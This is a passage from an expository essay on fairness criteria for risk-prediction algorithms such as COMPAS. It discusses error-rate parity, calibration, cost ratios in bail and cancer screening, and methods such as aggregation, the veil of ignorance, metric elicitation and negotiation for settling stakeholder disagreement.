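| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Undeserved Bs | 2 | 4 |
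| Undeserved Bs as a share of all Bs given | 20% | 20% |
| Undeserved Bs as a share of papers that deserve an A | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, an A student in Section 2, gets a B on a paper that deserved an A. He complains that the marking is unfair to his section, because A students there were four times as likely as those in Section 1 to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the same teacher would have given his paper the same B there, so he can complain about the mistake but not about how the teacher treats his section.

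Long then supposes that the teacher is slightly harsher with Section 1 and gives it 12 Bs, 3 of them undeserved. Section 1's false-positive rate is now 15%, still far below Section 2's 40%. Yet Filbert should be glad to be in Section 2, where the marking is more lenient.

This is convincing if the teacher treats the sections alike, which the table doesn't show. In Section 1, 18 of the 20 papers that got an A deserved it, but in Section 2 only 6 of the 10 did. A single standard could produce these figures if more of Section 2's papers were borderline, but so could a teacher who marked Section 2 harshly because of its bad reputation. In that case, Filbert would have a good reason to wish he had been in Section 1.

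Filbert's paper also stays the same when we imagine him in the other section, whereas a Black defendant's record might be different if he were white. The police might have stopped him less often, and he might have fewer earlier arrests and a lower score. So the defendant does have a reason to wish he belonged to the other group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Grant raises a similar problem, which Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". People from disadvantaged groups tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would stay out of trouble find it harder to show this.

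Long accepts part of this. He thinks scores should be corrected when biased policing makes them exaggerate Black defendants' risk. But Grant's point holds even if every record is accurate. Living in a poor neighbourhood may predict reoffending, and a resident who would never reoffend would still get a higher risk score because of his address.

### One threshold, two error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel raised a related objection in 2018. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, as well as on how the court treats the group's members. The two groups from the last section, with base rates of 50% and 30%, can illustrate this. Suppose that their members have the following risks:

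| | 50% group | 30% group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 people with a 60% risk | 300 people with a 60% risk |
| Not flagged | 500 people with a 40% risk | 700 people with a 17% risk |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The court flags everyone whose risk is above 50%, regardless of group. The false-positive rates differ only because a larger share of the harmless people in the 50% group look risky.

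The 40% is also an average that doesn't match anyone's chance of being flagged. The court flags every harmless person in that group whose risk is 60% and none whose risk is 40%. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) warn that equality between groups can conflict with treating similar individuals alike.

A change in policing can alter a group's false-positive rate even if the court changes nothing. Hellman imagines police who arrest the first 100 people they meet on the street. If police arrested another 1,000 people from the 50% group who posed no risk, the court would flag none of them. The group's false-positive rate would fall to 200 of 1,500, or 13%, below the other group's 17%. The court would appear fairer to the group, even though the police had wronged 1,000 of its members.

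The spread of risk within each group can also remove the gap in false-positive rates. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), a blog post, explains that a score can be calibrated in each group and still have equal error rates. Long's claim that a calibrated score used with a single threshold will produce a higher false-positive rate in the group with the higher base rate is therefore too strong. Suppose the 50% group has 500 people with an 80% risk and 500 with a 20% risk, while the 30% group has 380 people with a 63% risk and 620 with a 10% risk. If a court flags everyone above 50%, it wrongly flags about 20% of the people who would not be arrested and misses about 20% of those who would, in both groups. The court deserves no credit for these equal rates, because it used the same rule as before.

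A large gap in false-positive rates can still matter. Long himself says that each needless detention may harm a community more if it already has many, which could justify a higher threshold for its members. A gap can also be a sign that the scores are miscalibrated.

### The balance between the two mistakes

Hellman compares each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives, and doesn't endorse equal false-positive rates either. The ratio can reveal how a court weighs the two mistakes. If juries could convict Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, but white defendants only when it was beyond reasonable doubt, everyone would recognise the double standard. It would also lead to more wrongful convictions per wrongful acquittal among Black defendants than among white defendants. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives per false negative among Black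 defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants.

Hellman's measure can be equal across groups when false-positive rates are not. In the example with false-positive rates of 40% and 17%, the model made 200 mistakes of each kind in one group and 120 of each kind in the other, so the ratio is 1 to 1 in both. Hellman sometimes describes the measure as a ratio of rates instead of numbers. That version would differ between the groups, because dividing the false-positive rate by the false-negative rate gives 1 in the first (40% ÷ 40%) and about 0.43 in the second (17% ÷ 40%). But her comparison with Blackstone's rule, that ten guilty people should go free rather than one innocent person suffer, fits a ratio of numbers better.

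Hellman concedes that the ratio also depends on the mix of people the police arrest, so she treats a difference between groups as a reason for suspicion, not proof. The court should check whether its data exaggerate one group's offending. It should also ask whether using accurate data would compound an earlier injustice. For example, people who were abused as children may be more likely to reoffend, and a parole board that counts this against a man keeps him in prison partly because someone abused him.

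These are good questions, but a court should ask them whenever base rates differ between groups with such a history, not only when the ratios are unequal. Otherwise it would never ask them about the model that makes 200 mistakes of each kind in one group and 120 of each kind in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) give the ratio a similar role. They think fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios as initial evidence of unfairness.

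### Coins and rooms

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to show that nearly all these criteria are unnecessary for fairness. He imagines giving people coins at random and then sending them at random to one of two rooms. Each coin has a label that states its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the label, reports that chance as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Suppose that the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

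| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 people | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 people |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False-positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False-negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

No predictor could be expected to do better than this one, and its predictions don't depend on the room. Yet of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, it passes only calibration within groups. The ten it fails include Hellman's ratio, which is 3 to 1 in room A and 1 to 1 in room B. It fails them because room B has more coins that are hard to predict. The usual impossibility results can't explain the failures, since the base rates are equal.

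Hedden is judging predictions rather than what people do with them, and he allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. He also mentions different risk thresholds for different groups as a possible response to social injustice. A judge could therefore accept his argument about coins and still use separate thresholds.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden has chosen an unusual kind of prediction. Someone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but a court can't repeatedly test a defendant in this way, so it has to estimate his risk from what other people did. Viganò and colleagues think that predicting one person's conduct from other people's may violate a right to be treated as an individual. Hertweck (2023), in a summary also called *People are not coins*, adds that other moral reasons, such as preventing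 greater harm, can override this right. Even then, the predictions must be fair, and fairness might require equal error rates.

This reply shows only that the coins don't rule out a duty to equalise error rates among people, not that there is such a duty. Hedden's second version of the example is harder to answer in this way. He takes a perfectly calibrated model that predicts something like reoffending and assigns the people it scores to rooms at random. Such a model could learn from other people's records. Its error rates might still differ between the rooms, yet nobody would be treated unfairly because of the room they were in.

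A more important difference is that nobody assigns race at random. Hedden admits this, but says that one fair predictor with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require equal ones. Lazar and Stone (2023), whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, can accept his point. They argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be made more accurate for that group without unreasonable losses for others. In their view, using such a model reinforces injustice, especially when past injustice explains its mistakes. Hedden's rooms have no history of injustice, so his example doesn't count against their view.

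Other critics question whether calibration deserves its special place. Hu (2025), also in the encyclopedia's account, points out that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Suppose that 400 people all have a risk score of 50%, and that their new arrests look like this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| White | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The score is calibrated for Black people, white people, women and men, because half of each group has a new arrest. But it badly overstates the risk for Black women and white men. According to Hu, only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group people belong to, so calibration can't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone. Error rates can also be equal by race and by sex but unequal for Black women. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen notes that we don't usually think a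 lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and finds it difficult to see why algorithms should be different.

Some philosophers have looked for a weaker requirement to replace calibration. Benjamin Eva proposed that groups' average scores should reflect their base rates, but *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proved that this requirement still conflicts with equal error rates except in trivial cases. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) has since identified a condition called Spanning that follows from calibration and is compatible with equal error rates.

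### Two complaints from the same jail

The fourth premise, that harmless people should be equally exposed to detention, is most attractive when we know which people are harmless. Long imagines a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. If 50 men and 100 women are short enough and there are only 120 places, a fair organiser would hold a lottery that gave each person the same 20% chance of staying at home. A court can't do this, because it doesn't know which defendants are harmless. It can only decide how to treat people with a given risk.

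The court in the earlier example flags everyone above 50% and has false-positive rates of 40% and 17%. To bring the higher rate down to 17%, it would have to release about 286 of the 500 people in the 50% group who have a 60% risk, and about 171 of those released would have a new arrest. It would still detain all 300 people in the 30% group who have the same risk. Of those 300, 120 are harmless, and each could complain that the court released equally risky people because they belonged to the other group.

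So harmless people from both groups can complain. Under a single threshold, those in the 50% group can say the court detains harmless people like them more often. If the court equalizes false-positive rates instead, those in the 30% group can say it holds them to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard a common standard as an important kind of equality in its own right. Both complaints come from people in jail for crimes they would not have committed, so we can't use their harmlessness to decide between the complaints.

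Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, call a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes don't have the same prospects. *Fair equality of chances*, a poster on the same theory, shows that different criteria follow depending on what justifies unequal outcomes. If a person's true outcome is what justifies the decision, error rates should be equal. If people count as equal because they received the same decision, and the outcome determines how much they gain, predictive values should be equal, as with patients who all receive a treatment that helps only the ill.

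Which criterion is fair for bail depends on what justifies detention. If the justification is what the defendant would do if released, harmless people from both groups should face the same chance of jail. If it is the evidence before the court, two people with a 60% risk should be treated the same, whatever they would have done. Judges can act only on evidence, so a common risk threshold is the more plausible rule for them. But this rule does little for harmless people whose records make them look dangerous, and they have a strong claim to better evidence.

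Hellman suggests one way to provide it. Unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. A model that included race could then give housing no weight for Black defendants, and would make fewer mistakes. She thinks American law may well allow this use of race, though not separate thresholds.

Long would allow separate thresholds for a different reason, if detention harms one group more. Suppose the court treats the two mistakes as equally bad, but then learns that jail is twice as harmful for people in the 50% group, perhaps because they lose their jobs more easily. For them, *W* falls from 1 to 0.5 and the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. The court would release everyone in that group, so the group's false-positive rate would be zero, compared with 17% in the other group. Weighing each person's interests properly can therefore require unequal false-positive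 rates.

### When a missed case is the weightier complaint

Long also asks what would happen if a court used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of a new arrest. Equal false-positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones, so fewer Black defendants would get the money. This is a good objection to equal false-positive rates as a universal rule, but not to the argument from complaints. As with offers of treatment, the people with a complaint are those the model misses, so the argument would support equal false-negative rates. Long might still object to the result, because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. To equalize those rates, a court with a fixed budget would still have to move money from Black defendants to white ones.

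Aequitas, a toolkit for checking models for bias, makes this switch a general rule. According to Leben, its developers recommend equal false-positive rates when a flag leads to punishment and equal false-negative rates when it leads to help. Leben objects that the rule permits any amount of inequality in the other error, so a court could mistakenly release dangerous people from one group far more often than from another. Leben also objects that applying it requires knowing who is worse off, which is hard to judge when releasing a dangerous prisoner benefits the prisoner and harms the public.

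Most diagnosis is meant to help the patient, and a missed cancer is usually far worse for her than a false alarm. A patient whose cancer the model missed also has a better-founded complaint than the detainee, because she already had the disease when the model cleared her. If the four premises hold anywhere, they should hold here, and they support equal false-negative rates.

But a group's error rate depends on its mix of cases, as it does in court. Suppose a model finds 95% of advanced tumours and 60% of early ones, whoever the patient is. In one group, people wait a long time to see a doctor, and 80% of their tumours are advanced by the time of the scan, so the model misses 12% of their cancers. In another group, with better access to doctors, only 40% of the tumours are advanced, and the model misses 26%. The model is therefore unfair to the group with better access if we judge it by false-negative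 rates.

A hospital can respond to a real gap more easily than a court can. If a model misses more cancers in one group, the hospital can lower the threshold for that group and offer more follow-up scans. Patients in the other group with the same risk might complain that they weren't offered a scan, but the hospital can offer them one too, if it has the money and staff. If a court answered the same complaint from defendants by releasing everyone with a 60% risk, it would put other people in danger. Lowering the threshold works less well when a flag leads straight to major surgery, because a healthy woman who loses an organ needlessly also has a serious complaint.

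## How to choose when the parties disagree

Patients, defendants, judges and possible victims can all explain why they want a particular metric or cost ratio, but their reasons don't oblige anyone else to accept it. Neither a defendant's wish to go home nor a judge's fear of bad press settles which threshold the court should use. A court or hospital could resolve the disagreement in five ways. It could let one person decide, add up everyone's interests, ask what people would choose if they didn't know which party they would be, treat some mistakes as violations of rights, or have the parties settle the matter by a fair procedure.

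### Let the patient decide

Letting one person decide works well when either mistake would harm that person. Suppose that two women each have an 8% chance that a lump is cancer. One thinks a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so her threshold is about 5% and she should have the biopsy. The other had complications after an earlier biopsy and thinks a missed cancer is only 5 times as bad, so her threshold is about 17% and she should wait. Their doctor needs a calibrated probability to give them, but he doesn't have to decide which of them is right, and the model doesn't need a threshold.

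Many patients don't know their own ratio, as the bowel-scan experiment showed. People in it changed their minds after reading more about false alarms. A doctor can help by describing what each mistake would be like, but the description may steer the patient towards the doctor's view.

In court, the same approach fails because much of the harm falls on other people. At any risk above zero, a defendant would choose release and his possible victim would choose detention.

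Screening falls between these cases because patients share the follow-up appointments. Suppose a clinic has one appointment left this month and two patients want it. One has a 2% risk of cancer and a *W* of 99, so her threshold is 1%. The other has a 30% risk and a *W* of 4, so her threshold is 20%. Both are above their own thresholds, but the appointment is fifteen times as likely to find a cancer in the second patient. The first patient's higher *W* doesn't give her a better claim, because *W* compares two harms to the same person, and hers may be higher only because she minds biopsies less. The clinic therefore needs a common rule for offering appointments, although patients can still turn them down.

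### Add up everyone's interests

If the costs fall on several people, an obvious next step is to add them up. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about several measures of accuracy and fairness should combine them in a weighted sum:

overall value = constant + *w*₁ × *u*₁ + *w*₂ × *u*₂ + …

Here each *u* is how good the model is by one measure, and each *w* is the weight on that measure. The argument relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Kinney imagines one person for each measure, who cares only about that measure. He assumes that if all these people are indifferent between two lotteries, the overall judgement must rank the lotteries equally. Harsanyi's theorem shows that only a weighted sum satisfies this assumption.

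A simple case shows why. Suppose that one person cares only about sparing harmless defendants and another only about preventing crime, and that a coin toss decides which model the court gets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | Good for defendants, bad for crime prevention | Bad for defendants, good for crime prevention |
| Lottery B | Good for both | Bad for both |

Each person has a 50% chance of a good result in either lottery, so neither prefers one lottery to the other, and the overall judgement must treat the two as equally good. This requires an improvement for defendants to add the same value whether crime prevention is good or bad, as it does in a weighted sum.

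Many people would not be indifferent, though, because lottery A is certain to leave one side badly off and the other well off, while lottery B treats them alike. Kinney considers a related objection from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who think what matters is how people fare once the uncertainty is over. He concedes that the objection has significant power when the utilities are the well-being of real people. But he replies that his imaginary people only represent measures, and leaving a measure badly off does not wrong it.

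This is a reasonable reply when one official is weighing several measures. It doesn't help when the utilities belong to a defendant and his possible victim. Kinney's argument therefore doesn't show that a court should add up the parties' interests, although there may be other reasons to do so.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights either, and Kinney leaves them to deliberation. His premise allows a weight of zero, so a sum that left out defendants would satisfy it.

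Kinney's example with COMPAS shows how much the ratings depend on the choice of scale. He defined the utility of each measure as 1 divided by its distance from a perfect result. COMPAS scored 2.18 and 1.35 on two measures of accuracy, and 6.90 on equality of false-positive rates, even though those rates were 44% for Black defendants and 29% for everyone else. Someone who cared only about this kind of equality would have rated COMPAS higher than someone who cared only about either measure of accuracy. Kinney found this strange, and tried a logarithmic utility for fairness instead. With the same data, the 6.90 became 1.93, which is below the better of the two accuracy scores.

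In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) let stakeholders set the weights on different fairness metrics. Their program trains a model both to predict well and to do well on the weighted sum of these metrics, each a ratio between two groups where 1 means equality. They match each stakeholder with one metric. In the court example, based on COMPAS data, public safety advocates want people who reoffend and have similar records to get similar predictions, whatever their race. Civil rights organisations want the average prediction to be similar for each race. In the health example, the model predicts who will need at least ten medical visits in a year, and healthcare providers and public health officials disagree in much the same way.

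The table shows how each party's metric changes as the weight moves from the first party to the second:

| Weights | Public safety advocates | Civil rights organisations | Healthcare providers | Public health officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Equal weights required a larger concession from the public safety advocates than from the healthcare providers. At 50% each, the advocates' score had fallen three-quarters of the way from its highest value in the table to its lowest, while the providers' score had fallen only 40% of the way. Parties who bargain over weights should therefore look at the results those weights produce before they agree.

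No actual stakeholders took part. Rahman and colleagues call the preferences "hypothetical but literature-informed", and the list of stakeholders in the court case includes no judges, defendants or victims. All eight metrics in the framework also measure equality between people or groups, so none of them measures how bad a needless month in jail is.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) start instead from the consequences, with each party scoring every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. The software calculates each party's expected score for each action, then tries several rules for reaching a compromise. Using the same scale for everyone can hide large differences in what the parties stand to lose. If a defendant's scale runs from a month in jail to freedom, and a taxpayer's runs from paying a few dollars to paying nothing, adding their scores gives both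 differences equal weight.

The user still has to choose the metrics that the software uses to pick the best compromise rule. Vineis and colleagues also assume that the parties report their preferences honestly, although a party could get a better result by exaggerating.

### Choose without knowing who you will be

To stop people from favouring themselves, the philosopher John Rawls imagined them choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance". They would know general facts about psychology, economics and politics, but not their own characteristics or place in society (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Applied to bail, this means choosing a rule without knowing whether you will be the defendant or the person he might attack.

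Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose. According to *Original Position Arguments*, Harsanyi thought that someone in complete ignorance should treat every outcome as equally likely and maximise expected utility, which favours the policy with the highest average utility. Rawls gave priority to the people who would be worst off.

Suppose a month in jail is a loss of 1 and an attack is a loss of 10. If the court releases a particular defendant, there is a 2.5% chance that he will attack a particular neighbour during that month.

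| | Detain | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Loses 1 | Loses nothing |
| Neighbour | Loses nothing | 2.5% chance of losing 10 |
| Average expected loss | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Worst loss that anyone could suffer | 1 | 10 |
| Expected loss of the person with the worse prospects | 1 | 0.25 |

Harsanyi's method favours release, and would favour detention only if the risk were above 10%. This is the same rule Stevenson and Mayson derived from constitutional law, since averaging over two people only halves both sides of the comparison.

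The maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Someone who followed it would detain the defendant even if the risk were 0.1%. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that the rule would lead to absurd decisions, and jailing everyone who has any chance of committing a serious crime seems to be one of them.

But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. A standard of fair distribution could compare people's prospects instead of their worst possible outcomes. By that standard, release is the better choice in the last row of the table, because a defendant who is certain to go to jail has worse prospects than a neighbour with a small risk of attack. Priority for the worst off can therefore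 support either decision, depending on whether we identify the worst-off person before or after we know if an attack happens. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's objection to Kinney also depends on when we identify that person.

Maximin also ignores how many people suffer the worst loss. If that loss is jail under two policies, maximin ranks them equally even if one jails two people and the other two hundred. Some philosophers prefer a version that breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off person under each policy, then the third, and so on.

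In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak defends a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, in which everyone's interests matter but those of the relatively worse off matter more. On this view, detention in the example would be the better choice only if the victim's loss counted more than four times as heavily as the defendant's, because the average expected loss from detention is four times that from release.

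There is some evidence that imagining the veil changes people's minds. In two experiments about allocating scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers asked people which policy they would prefer if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. Participants became more willing to save younger patients, and older participants, who had opposed doing so, came to favour it.

In criminal justice, the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) describes a survey of more than 500 American adults by Nicholas Scurich of the University of California, Irvine. Most said that, as a matter of policy, wrongful convictions are worse than wrongful acquittals. When he then asked which mistake's consequences they would rather suffer themselves, more than a quarter effectively reversed their position.

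Scurich describes his second question as a veil of ignorance, but someone behind the veil would need to consider both how bad each mistake would be and how likely they are to suffer it. The question covers only the first. Some wrongful acquittals lead to no further crime, whereas every wrongful conviction harms the person convicted.

A deeper objection is that the actual defendant never agreed to the gamble. If he would have accepted a rule without knowing who he was, that may show the rule is impartial, but it doesn't show that he has consented to a month in jail.

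### Treat some mistakes as violations of rights

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, *W* is 0.1, and a court should convict only when it is at least 91% sure of guilt. That is within the 90% to 99% range that lawyers sometimes give for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

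However, a ratio doesn't capture the belief that innocent people have a right not to be punished. A court that only weighed mistakes by the ratio would knowingly convict one innocent person if that kept eleven guilty people from escaping. Someone who believes in the right would refuse, however many guilty people escaped. No court can avoid every mistake, so in practice the right requires strong evidence against each person before the court punishes them.

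There is a case for extending the same protection to people whom a model expects to offend, because jail is just as unpleasant before a trial as after one, and the law presumes defendants innocent before trial. But a 91% threshold would in effect end detention based on predicted violence, since even in COMPAS's highest-risk group only 2.5% were rearrested for a violent offence within a month.

Blackstone's ratio may not carry over to prediction, because he divided people into the guilty and the innocent, and nobody is guilty of a predicted crime yet. A rule against jailing the innocent would protect both true and false positives, so a court can't use it to decide how to trade one group off against the other.

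The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* also points out that when a crime did occur, convicting the wrong person means that the guilty person went free. Even someone who cares only about public safety therefore has a reason to avoid wrongful convictions. This reason doesn't apply to needless detention unless the jail is full, because only then could detaining a harmless defendant lead to a dangerous one's release.

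Supporters of detention can add that it isn't punishment. Governments quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, and may do so even when infection is unlikely. But quarantine applies to anyone who may carry the disease, whereas bail decisions apply only to people under arrest. If a 2.5% risk of violence justified a month in jail, it would also justify jailing a passer-by with the same risk, which hardly anyone would accept. The charge can't justify treating the defendant as more dangerous, because we have assumed that the two risks are equal. The presumption of innocence may not supply a threshold for predicted crimes, but it makes it hard to justify giving the defendant's liberty less weight than the passer-by's.

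The main objection to relying on rights is that victims have them too. One reply is that the state itself jails defendants, while someone else commits the crime. But the state also has a duty to protect people, and a right that forbids detention at a 2.5% risk might not forbid it at 60%. Courts would still need a way to compare harms to decide where the limit lies.

Most Americans don't seem to share Blackstone's view. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, the legal scholars Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell summarised surveys of more than 12,000 people and found that 63% considered wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally harmful. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed. People often choose the middle option in a survey, but these attitudes also predicted behaviour. Mock jurors who thought the two mistakes equally bad, or wrongful acquittals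 worse, were more likely to convict. In a later experiment, a defence lawyer's reminder of Blackstone's ratio did not weaken that tendency.

These results would be a good reason to revise the ratio if it only expressed shared values. But if the ratio protects a right, they are a reason to worry about juries, because a right that depended on majority support would not protect unpopular people.

### Find out each person's ratio

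The last approach is to involve the parties in choosing the metric. That requires a way to find out what they want, and people struggle to state a cost ratio when asked.

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced a method that asks people only which of two models they prefer. It assumes that a person gives a fixed weight, *a*, to each true negative and 1 − *a* to each true positive. The best model for her then flags everyone with a predicted probability of at least *a*. Her favourite threshold therefore reveals her weights, and her cost ratio is

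*W* = (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*.

To find the threshold, a program shows her pairs of results from thresholds of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If she likes the results at 25% better than those at 0% or 50%, her favourite threshold must lie between 0% and 50%, and the program repeats the process within that range. Each round halves the range, so five rounds narrow it to about 3 percentage points.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried this with ten people in their twenties, who compared models for diagnosing breast cancer. The thresholds imply these cost ratios:

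| Threshold | *W* | People |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 31 | 2 |
| 12.5% | 7 | 3 |
| 14.1% | 6.1 | 3 |
| 32.8% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 35.9% | 1.8 | 1 |

All ten participants thought missed cancers were worse than false alarms, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. For nine of them, the weights the method found agreed with at least 87% of their choices in 15 further comparisons.

The search is much less precise for people who care a great deal about missed cases. If it stops at a threshold of 3.1%, the person's true threshold could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 4.7%, so their *W*, estimated at 31, could be anywhere from 20 to 63. Participants also had to guess how each mistake would affect patients, for example through money or distress, and said that a description of these effects would have made the comparisons easier.

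Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo extend the method to fairness in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*. They first ask a person to compare models that treat every group identically, so that her choice can depend only on the two kinds of mistake. Next they add gaps between groups to find out which gaps matter most to her. Finally they work out how much overall performance she would give up to reduce those gaps.

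They suggest that the answers could come from one expert, a group of experts or a whole population of users. But the method needs a single answer to each comparison, and people in a population will usually disagree. Ali and colleagues' ten participants had ratios from 1.8 to 31. Each participant could use their own ratio in diagnosis, but a court that found the same spread among citizens would have to choose one.

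### Negotiate

In *EARN Fairness* (explain, ask, review and negotiate), Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people with no background in AI to choose a fairness metric for a model that rates people's credit as good or bad. In individual sessions, participants explored eight metrics with an interactive tool and ranked their top three. They then negotiated in teams of six to agree on a metric, although one person missed the team session.

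These metrics got the most first choices, including two ties:

| Metric | What it requires | First choices | Points (3 for first, 2 for second, 1 for third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal rates of good ratings among people who are alike in, say, savings or employment | 7 | 36 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same rating if the person's age or gender were different | 6 | 21 |
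| Consistency | Similar ratings for similar people | 5 | 23 |

The method of counting can affect the result even in a simple vote. Counterfactual fairness came second by number of first choices, but consistency came second by points.

The researchers put people with different preferences in each team and let them negotiate freely. One team voted, dropped the less popular metrics and then split three against three. In another, everyone explained their reasons in turn, but nobody changed their mind, and the team couldn't vote because it insisted on unanimity. The third team held a debate, with two people doing most of the arguing.

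All three teams reached agreement by combining metrics. Two decided to check conditional statistical parity first, with metrics for individuals as a backup. The debating team chose the reverse order.

Adding metrics to a list is an easy way to agree because nobody has to give anything up. The teams didn't have to pick a model that satisfied the whole list, or accept the extra mistakes such a model might make, so they would still have to resolve most of their disagreement when putting the list into practice. *I think this is fair* (2025) mentions that developers can require the model to meet every metric, give each metric a weight, or prioritise some metrics over others. The first option may be impossible when the metrics conflict, the second requires choosing weights, and the third favours the people whose metrics rank highest.

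All the participants were also people whom a credit model might rate, and no lenders took part. The study shows that people on the same side can agree, but it is harder to get a defendant and a frightened neighbour to agree. In the role-play experiment on recidivism prediction, learning about the other stakeholders didn't change anyone's priorities.

### People who are not in the room

Some of the people with the most at stake can't take part in any negotiation. Nobody knows who a released defendant's future victims will be. Past victims could speak for them, but those who volunteer may have had unusually bad experiences. In medicine, a screening programme can easily consult the patients who attend. People it never tests are harder to reach, and they may wait longer for a scan if the programme lowers its threshold and false alarms fill the appointments.

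Yokota and Nakao point out that vulnerable groups suffer most from AI systems' mistakes but rarely take part in decisions about those systems. They also warn that majority views can drown out minority ones, and that people may distrust the process if nobody explains how much each opinion counts. Vineis and colleagues mention the risk of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly to appear to have listened.

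Even if everyone took part, a majority could vote to place a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose a town of 10,000 votes on a stricter bail rule that would put 100 more people in jail for a month. Everyone else would feel a little safer, which each values as much as avoiding one hour in jail. If people vote in their own interest, the rule passes by 9,900 votes to 100. Yet the detainees would spend a total of 3,000 days in jail, while the combined benefit to everyone else would be equivalent to avoiding about 410 days.

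Suppose the town instead picked the 100 detainees by lottery from all its residents. Everyone would have a 1% chance of a month in jail, or about seven hours in jail on average, in return for a benefit worth one hour. A large majority would vote against the rule. The original vote succeeded only because most people knew they would never be jailed.

A larger benefit could reverse this second result. If everyone valued the extra safety at ten hours, even people behind a veil of ignorance would vote for the rule. The 100 detainees could still object that the town was using them to reassure their neighbours, and the size of the majority wouldn't answer that objection.

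Majorities have a better claim to decide when they share the burden, as taxpayers do when they vote to pay for more follow-up scans. A town that wanted stricter bail could share some of the burden by compensating people who were detained and later acquitted. Voters might then be less willing to impose this harm, because their taxes would pay for some of it.
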